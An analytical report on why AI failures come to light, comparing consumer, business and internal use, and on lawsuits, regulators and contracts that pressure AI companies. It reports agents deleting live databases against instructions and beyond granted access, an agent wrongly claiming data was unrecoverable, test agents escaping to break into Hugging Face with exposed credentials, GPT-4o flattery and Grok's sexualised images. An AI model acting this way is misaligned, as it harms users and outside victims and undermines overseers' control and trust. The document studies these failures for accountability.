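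OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic update came to be released. The update did well on automated tests with fixed sets of questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

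User ratings probably contributed too. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the main signal has 80% of the weight, but loses by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two signals have equal weight.

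Consumers therefore gave OpenAI conflicting feedback. They rated the model well because people tend to approve of a response that compliments them. But they criticized it in public posts, because people could read others' conversations there without being flattered themselves. A company that relied only on ratings and usage figures could have kept the update for much longer.

OpenAI had not announced the change in advance, so users had to work out for themselves that ChatGPT was behaving differently. Willison (2025) called the company's first statement "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one, which came out on May 2, eight days after the rollout began. He compared it to the report an engineering team writes after an outage.

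### Why outsiders could count Grok's images

xAI's chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, where people can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result for anyone to see. From late December 2025, users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. According to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

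Two outside organisations estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The New York Times used AI models to sort 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000. Scaling that up to all the images from a slightly longer period gives more than 23,000. With 101 cases in the sample, chance could move that estimate by about 20% in either direction, which would not change the conclusion.

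The people who asked for these images got what they wanted, so the complaints came from the women in the photographs, who could complain because the images were public. On January 8, X limited image creation to users who paid for certain features. It announced further restrictions the following week, after a backlash in many countries (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

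Those restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still make sexual images in private. Nobody outside xAI can count those images, and a woman may never learn that one of them shows her. Outsiders can easily observe consumer use only when the results appear in public or users choose to share them.

### What consumers don't see

Consumers are unlikely to notice errors they can't check. People usually ask about a lease because they don't understand leases. The average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 was sending messages at a rate of about 1,340 a year. If the share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 3%, that person would get about 40 wrong answers a year instead of 13, and might not notice any of them.

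Slow harms are also hard to see because no single conversation stands out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional problems rarely produce an event that anyone reports. All the cases in its collection came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from children.

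One attempt to count harmful conversations about suicide shows that the count depends heavily on who has the data. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and twelve for 2025, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

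Nearly all of the apparent increase in harm, at least five-thousandfold in a year, must come from three composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Of the other nine entries, six were about individuals and three described safety tests. News reports had found a handful of people, while OpenAI could search its own conversations and describe large numbers of users.

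### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

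The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded. A less experienced customer might have believed the agent and lost the records for good, so expertise mattered for both noticing the failure and limiting the damage.

Lemkin had been posting about the experiment on social media throughout, so the failure became public. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on July 20. NDTV reports that Masad promised a refund and an investigation. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

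In April 2026, a similar failure hit PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token on the computer and used it to delete the company's live database, which was hosted by Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

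The next day, Crane published a long post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Within days, Railway recovered the data and changed its system. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through the API did not. The token also gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the task required. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

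Railway knew about the difference before Crane's post but changed the rule only afterwards. On April 13, another customer lost data through the same API command, with no sign that an AI agent was involved, and asked for help on the company's forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated.

Three companies had a part in the PocketOS failure. Railway published its account, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). When one company makes the model, another the tool and a third the database, each can reasonably regard the failure as mostly someone else's responsibility.

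### Why businesses notice more and tell less

Businesses keep logs of which program did what and when. Railway could identify the exact command that deleted Crane's data. A consumer has the text of the conversation, which doesn't show what a better answer would have been.

Businesses can also measure the results of many tasks. For example, they can see whether a database has been deleted or whether code passes its tests. Even when individual errors are hard to spot, a business can check a sample. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort 100,000 claims a month and has experts recheck 1,000 of them at random. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, the experts will find about 30 errors instead of 10, a difference too large to blame on chance. The consumer who got 40 wrong answers in a year has no similar way to measure the model's error rate.

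Automatic monitoring helps less with AI than with other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Part of the reason was that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But wrong answers are also harder for a monitor to detect than a slow or unresponsive server, because a fluent wrong answer looks like any other answer. Chen and colleagues note that users often report such cases.

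Businesses keep many of the model failures they notice private. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reports on X of AI systems deceiving their users, notes that professional developers may be unable to share transcripts because of confidentiality. A bank that announced that its model had misread loan applications would worry its customers and invite questions from regulators. It could get most of the benefit of reporting the problem, without the embarrassment, by telling the AI company privately.

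Lemkin and Crane were unusual business users because each ran a company and could decide alone to publish. An employee of a large bank who watched an agent delete a database would need permission, and the bank's lawyers would probably refuse it.

People affected by a business's use of AI may not know that a model was involved. If a model wrongly rejects a rental application, the applicant has a strong motive to complain but sees only the refusal. The landlord's software company has good evidence of the error in its log but no particular reason to read it, so the failure can go unnoticed.

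### What zero data retention hides

Some businesses have contracts with a "zero data retention" term, which means the AI company does not keep their inputs and outputs. An automatic filter can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody at the AI company can review it afterwards.

Misuse is easier to hide when the AI company discards every request after checking it. Suppose someone steals a bank employee's login and spreads an attack over fifty requests, two weeks and five accounts. Each request may look harmless, and only the whole series, which the company never sees, shows the attack. The company also has no copy to examine if the bank later complains about a bad answer, unless the bank supplies one.

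When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer with zero data retention. From June 9, it kept those models' inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and customers who insisted on zero retention had to use older models. The change did not affect personal plans because, as Anthropic explains, it already kept consumers' conversations.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the rule. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many understood the security argument but found the rule hard to work under. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers and change contracts, and confidentiality rules may limit who can read the data. Anthropic also stressed that it does not train on business data without explicit permission.

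On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to detect patterns of misuse across related requests while preserving zero retention. OpenAI's systems would send the company a narrowly defined safety signal.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave way two weeks later. Its new system lets a business keep the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of those records for signs of cyberattacks, weapons work or stolen credentials, and sends any warning to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to review it. Anthropic is introducing the system in stages from autumn 2026, and eligible customers got zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. Other businesses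 can use the Fable models under the standard 30-day rule.

Under the compromise, the software still detects misuse, but its warnings go to the customer. If a model misbehaves inside a bank, the bank may learn of it before Anthropic does, or Anthropic may never learn of it. Each customer sees only its own warnings, so it is unclear whether anyone could connect the parts of an attack that affected several customers. The software looks for serious misuse, so it would not flag an ordinary mistake such as an invented legal citation.

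Large businesses got the rule changed in less than three months. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, and says the prospectus discusses the issue. An AI company can therefore see more of what its consumers do than of what its most cautious business customers do, and a move toward enterprise would widen that gap.

### When the AI company is the user

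AI companies also run models internally, where no customer can notice a failure and complain. These models are often stronger than the ones they sell, and sometimes have safeguards switched off for testing.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was the first to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face published this account on July 16 and reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was.

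OpenAI's technical report dates the intrusion to July 11–13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. On July 20, after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials, it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it went public the next day. OpenAI (2026) says its security team found the activity internally, which fits this timeline, but by then the victim's account had been public for three days.

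Hugging Face published a 23-page report with further details in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to say more. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, disclosing that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services, including a few during other tests. It said it would continue notifying the services' owners, some of whom presumably had not known. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

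Hugging Face has a security team and its own AI tools. If the agents had entered only a smaller company's systems, the intrusion might have gone unnoticed until OpenAI checked its own records, or perhaps never have been discovered.

An earlier failure at Amazon had no outside victim with a reason to report it. In December 2025, according to the Financial Times, Amazon's engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's report appeared about two months later. It relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Amazon had written up the outage, but The Decoder reports that the document was internal.

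Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had given the tool too much access. It added that the outage affected one minor service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. A company that classifies such a case as user error will not count it as an AI failure. The PocketOS deletion also depended on a token with too much access, but nearly everyone who wrote about it blamed the agent.

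| Failure | Setting | Who made it public | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Consumer | Users | Days |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | Consumer | Anyone could see them on X | None |
| Replit deletion, July 2025 | Business | The customer | Days |
| PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Business | The customer's founder | One day |
| Kiro outage, December 2025 | Internal | Unnamed employees | About two months |
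| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Internal | The victim, then OpenAI | 3–5 days for the break-in, 8–10 for OpenAI's role |

The table includes only failures that became public, so the delays can't show how many never did. For both businesses in the table, the person who suffered the loss also had the authority to publish.

### What the incident databases can show

Public databases are the main attempt to collect failures from every setting. The AI Incident Database added 233 cases for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 cases in one month at the start of 2026. The totals differ so much because the databases use different methods and thresholds for inclusion.

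Growth in use could have produced the 55% rise even if each use had become safer. ChatGPT alone went from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to about 700 million in July. Mengesha and colleagues argue more generally that a raw count depends on the amount of use, the rate of harm and the chance that anyone reports it.

The chance that a failure gets reported can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI leads to more reports, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy. It says underreporting is probably the larger effect by far. Companies' own figures have a different problem, because companies that look harder for misuse find more of it.

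*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. News coverage favours large companies in English-speaking countries, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' official filings. OpenAI was linked to more incidents in that sample than any company except Google's parent, Alphabet. Since ChatGPT is the most widely used assistant, that count is weak evidence that OpenAI's models fail more often.

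The entries for the two deleted databases came from news stories and contain mistakes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. A report on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database, Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25". April 25 was a Saturday, and Crane wrote in a post that day that the deletion had happened the day before.

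None of this allows a fair comparison between consumer and business failures. Suppose a database holds 80 consumer cases and 20 business cases, but captures one in 100 consumer failures and only one in 1,000 business failures. The true numbers are then 8,000 and 20,000, so business use appears to have a quarter as many failures as consumer use but actually has two and a half times as many. Nobody knows the real reporting rates. No published study appears to compare how often people detect AI failures in consumer, business and internal use. The nearest substitute is the Microsoft study, which compares AI services with other cloud services.

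The companies hold the full records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that outsiders cannot analyse incidents or hold developers accountable while the reports stay internal. Some laws now require reporting, but Mengesha and colleagues describe them as narrow. The European Union's AI Act makes providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report serious incidents to its AI Office, but does not require anyone to publish the reports. California's law covers only a handful of frontier developers and the most serious events, and New York's will do the same from 2027. The two state laws probably would not cover an agent that deletes a small company's database.

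### Does wide release find problems early?

AI companies often defend releasing models widely by arguing that society finds problems that laboratories miss. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that its tests "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps the company spot subtle problems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, similarly concluded from the July break-in that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needed broad access to AI.

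If a failure occurs once in a million messages, a test with 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of producing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about three million messages. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week, or three million in less than two minutes.

But a failure that occurs isn't yet a failure that anyone reports. If m is the number of messages a week, p the failure rate and q the share of failures that someone recognises and publishes, the number of weeks needed for a 95% chance of at least one public report is about

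t = 3 / (m × p × q).

Suppose one in a thousand of these failures leads to a public report. A release to all of ChatGPT's users would then produce a report within about 28 hours, while a release to 1% of them would take 17 weeks. If the model were available only to businesses, which sent a billion messages a week and published one failure in 100,000, the first report would take almost six years. The business message volume and publication rate are invented, but they show how confidentiality can delay public knowledge far more than a smaller number of users does.

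The calculation leaves out private reports. If businesses promptly tell the AI company about failures, the company may fix them without the public knowing. That would be enough for a broken feature, but it would not help other customers judge the product or researchers see that several companies' models share a fault.

Critics of wide release can point to the people harmed when problems are found this way. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) records that restrictions on Grok came only after widespread harm. The women in the photographs had not agreed to take part in a test, and deleting an image does not undo its spread. A few testers making obvious requests would have found the problem in an afternoon, so xAI did not need millions of images to discover it.

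The GPT-4o episode is weaker support for wide release than it first appears. The flattery was common enough to show up in a small trial, and OpenAI's expert testers had sensed that something was wrong, but the trial had no way to turn that suspicion into a decision. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a release and to let users who want to give feedback try models early. If this works, a few thousand volunteers could catch the next such problem before it reaches hundreds of millions of people.

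Wide release also gives no early warning of slow harms. If dependence on a chatbot takes a year to develop, a company that releases to everyone on the first day will learn of the problem only after everyone has been exposed for a year. A gradual release would expose fewer people, provided the company follows the first users for long enough before admitting the rest, but few companies competing for subscribers would wait a year.

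Consumer chat gives only limited warning of how agents fail, because people who ask for recipes don't give a model the power to delete anything. The public reports of agents deleting things came from founders of small companies and independent developers, who use the same tools as large businesses but don't need anyone's permission to post. Public knowledge of these failures may depend more on whether they keep access to the strongest models than on whether the average free user does. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to selected partners, none of whom are small-company founders or independent developers.

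## Who puts pressure on AI companies to fix failures?

Consumers put pressure on AI companies mainly through lawyers and elected officials, while large businesses negotiate directly and can switch to a competitor. Both groups mostly ask for what they need themselves. People harmed by a model they never chose to use depend on general laws, which in 2026 were either very new or written for other purposes.

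### Leaving, complaining and organising

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways customers respond when a product gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave, the seller loses money but doesn't learn what went wrong. The seller learns that from complaints, but complaining takes effort, and sellers listen more closely to customers who could leave.

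A large business can put more pressure on an AI company by threatening to leave than a consumer can, because it pays far more. Anthropic's large customers paid an average of $2.2 million each in the year to September 2026, as much as about 9,200 people on $20-a-month plans. When a free ChatGPT user leaves, OpenAI loses less than $3 a year in advertising revenue and saves about as much in computing. But a company that has built its software around one model can't switch quickly, so Hirschman's theory predicts that it will complain before it leaves.

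Hirschman also warned that competition can hide a problem. Suppose a million people leave ChatGPT for Claude because they are tired of flattery, and a million leave Claude for ChatGPT for the same reason. Neither company loses revenue or learns that its customers dislike flattery.

Another economist, Mancur Olson, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A fix to a shared model helps every user, including those who did nothing to get it, so each user is tempted to leave the work to others. If the fix is worth V to all users together, one customer receives a share s of that value, and getting the fix costs C, that customer will act alone only if

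s × V > C.

Suppose a fix is worth $2 to each of 100 million consumers and $5 million to each of ten banks, and that proving the fault and pressing for the fix costs $500,000. The fix is worth four times as much in total to the consumers as to the banks, but only a bank would gain enough on its own to justify spending $500,000.

Consumers sometimes win quickly. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for subscribers within days in August 2025, and cancelled its planned cut to the $200 plan after a backlash in October 2026. In both cases, users could see what they were losing and could easily post a complaint. Consumers probably do worst when a failure is hard to see and expensive to prove. They then need someone with a larger stake to act for them, such as a lawyer who takes a share of the damages or an attorney general seeking re-election.

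### Families' lawsuits

Families of young people who died have had the clearest effect on consumer chatbots so far. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. That October, Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle the case and several others on undisclosed terms.

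OpenAI moved faster. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and Altman on August 26, 2025, alleging that GPT-4o had given their teenage son instructions for suicide, according to the Washington Examiner's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. By September 2, OpenAI had promised parental controls within a month, and it launched them on September 29. OpenAI faced other pressure that month, but the promise came so soon after the suit that the two are very likely connected.

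These plaintiffs have unusually good evidence, because the conversations are often still on the user's account. Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. The court still has to decide whether the conversations caused Mathias's death.

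Lawyers have largely solved the problem of organising. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation and advocacy group, announced three new suits in October, including Habib's, after about a dozen earlier ones. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated cases in California. Coordination lets the families share the cost of experts and documents, which lowers C for each family. But as of December 2026, the families still did not know whether the law makes OpenAI responsible. If the company settles, as Character.AI did, the public may never see the documents.

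Lawsuits put pressure on AI companies over deaths and other severe harms, but someone who lost $300 by following a chatbot's bad tax advice won't find a lawyer to take the case.

### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can act on small harms to many people, and voters elect them in 43 states. Their first success with OpenAI came from a power that had little to do with consumers. In 2025, OpenAI needed California and Delaware to accept its plan to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. On September 5, the two states' attorneys general warned OpenAI's board that the recent deaths were "unacceptable" and that their offices would enforce its charitable mission, according to MLex (2025). When the states let the plan go ahead that October, OpenAI agreed that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt the release of a model. The states could demand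 this because they could block the plan, and they won't have a similar opportunity again soon.

Since then, states have relied on lawsuits. Florida sued first, in June 2026, naming both OpenAI and Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that these states filed in their own courts but used the same lawyers and large identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from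 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

OpenAI replied that its protections for young people go beyond those of many competitors. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August, after Florida sued. The other states didn't sue until October, so their suits can't have caused the launch.

The states are following the strategy they used against Meta, which 42 attorneys general sued in 2023. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that seven of the eight in the October group are Republicans, so this coalition is much smaller and more partisan. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts Meta's August 2026 settlement at $18 billion, though Newsroom America mentions only $942 million won from Meta. A penalty of $18 billion would exceed OpenAI's 2025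 revenue. The Meta settlement took nearly three years to obtain, and an AI company may replace its main model several times in that period.

States could also lose some of this power. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general asked Congress not to override state AI laws, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress left the override out of that year's defence bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

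### Federal and European consumer protection

The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The companies had to answer, but such an inquiry imposes no penalty and requires no changes. OpenAI had promised its parental controls nine days earlier, so the Raine lawsuit is a better explanation for them than the inquiry.

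European data-protection authorities can act quickly. In March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned four weeks later with an age check for Italian users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. In December 2024, the same authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI contested the fine. Losing its Italian users for a month probably did more than the fine to make OpenAI change the product.

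The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. X is one of them, so the European Commission was able to open an investigation in January 2026 into Grok's sexualised images, with possible fines of up to 6% of global turnover. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. A company that served only businesses would fall below the threshold, however powerful its models were.

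California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, similarly excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service or its own operations. It requires companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people who are harmed sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Lawmakers wrote these rules after public anger about harm to consumers, and the rules mostly cover that kind of harm.

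### What businesses ask for

Business customers put pressure on AI companies first through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms have capped its liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $2,400 a year and loses a database worth $500,000 could recover at most $2,400. A customer that spends millions starts with a higher cap and can negotiate the terms.

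Large buyers also test models on their own documents and ask for audits. In a common one, SOC 2, an outside accountant checks the seller's security controls. Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI risks. These audits show whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but they don't measure how often its model makes mistakes such as misreading a loan application.

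Industry regulators can strengthen a buyer's position. Since January 2025, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms has required banks and insurers to secure a contractual right to inspect and audit technology suppliers that support critical functions. A bank can tell an AI company that it can't legally buy the product without this clause, which makes the request harder to refuse.

Insurers can put pressure on AI companies both by excluding AI losses and by covering them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. A business whose insurer adopts them has to pay for such harm itself, so it has more reason to insist on a reliable model. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors in 2025, after the startup Armilla had assessed the model. If such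 cover becomes common, insurers will have a financial reason to measure failure rates, and they could compare them across many customers that never speak to each other.

Business customers can also threaten to switch suppliers. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to resist long contracts and consider using several models. In Hirschman's terms, this keeps exit easy, which gives suppliers more reason to act on complaints. Forrester cites rising prices and dependence on one supplier, but does not discuss harm to anyone outside the buyer's company.

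### Do large buyers protect anyone else?

Businesses that use AI models press AI companies to fix failures mainly when harm to outsiders would cost those businesses money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A company that knows it will have to pay for such errors has a reason to demand a more accurate model.

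A business's financial incentive to prevent errors that harm outsiders depends on how likely those outsiders are to claim successfully. Suppose each error costs an outsider $1,000, but only one victim in fifty finds out, complains and recovers the full amount. The business then expects to pay $20 per error, so it makes financial sense to spend only up to $20 to prevent each $1,000 loss.

In the dispute over Fable's data retention, the buyers' interests actually conflicted with those of outsiders. The attacks that Anthropic hoped to detect would mostly hurt people outside the customer's company. But the confidentiality duties that banks, hospitals and law firms cited are partly duties to patients and clients, so the buyers were protecting some third parties at the possible expense of others. The buyers got their way within three months, while Character.AI took a year to change its product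 after Garcia sued.

Outsiders can still benefit when the company fixes a shared product. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to every customer who used the API. A clause in one bank's contract doesn't help other customers. A business choosing between a product fix and a contract clause will usually prefer whichever is quicker, which is often the clause.

People harmed by a business's software can also sue the company that supplied it. SafeRent Solutions sold American landlords a score for rental applicants. Renters who used housing vouchers argued that the score discriminated against them, and in 2024 SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million. It agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless outside experts had validated its method. SafeRent's customers, the landlords, had not forced this change. The score did not come from a frontier model,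 but an applicant rejected by a language model would have the same difficulty discovering that software was involved.

### Laws that apply whoever the customer is

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, whether they sell them to consumers or businesses. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary code that commits them to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit would most help people who didn't choose the model, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

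California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters for failures that no customer can see. New York's RAISE Act is similar. From January 2027, it will require reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

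SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its parameters stolen counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law may therefore not cover an agent that breaks into another company but injures nobody.

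### California's suit over the July break-in

This may be why California did not sue OpenAI under SB 53. On November 16, 2026, it sued over the Hugging Face attack under two older, broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It also argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how closely it monitored those tests.

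The suit shows that a subpoena can reveal much more than voluntary disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California lists attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health data.

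California's complaint also disputes OpenAI's account of who found the July attack. OpenAI has said that its own security team detected the activity, but California says the company claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

A subpoena has limits too. California served one on OpenAI on September 30, while also monitoring whether other AI companies comply with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state complains that OpenAI sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, which *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI has not conceded this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had shared detailed technical and independent reports and would keep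 working with the attorney general. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, and it wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state is challenging. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can instead count misleading statements, which is how California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in a case about medical implants. But a court order on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, since it would bind the company before the next failure.

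### The European investigations

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, the Commission asked the companies for details of the summer's break-ins and whether any EU organisations were affected. On December 4, its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

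Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiries as the first test of the AI Act's enforcement. The main dispute is whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers have contested this, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover such incidents during internal tests, when customers are least able to press for fixes because nobody outside the company is using the model.

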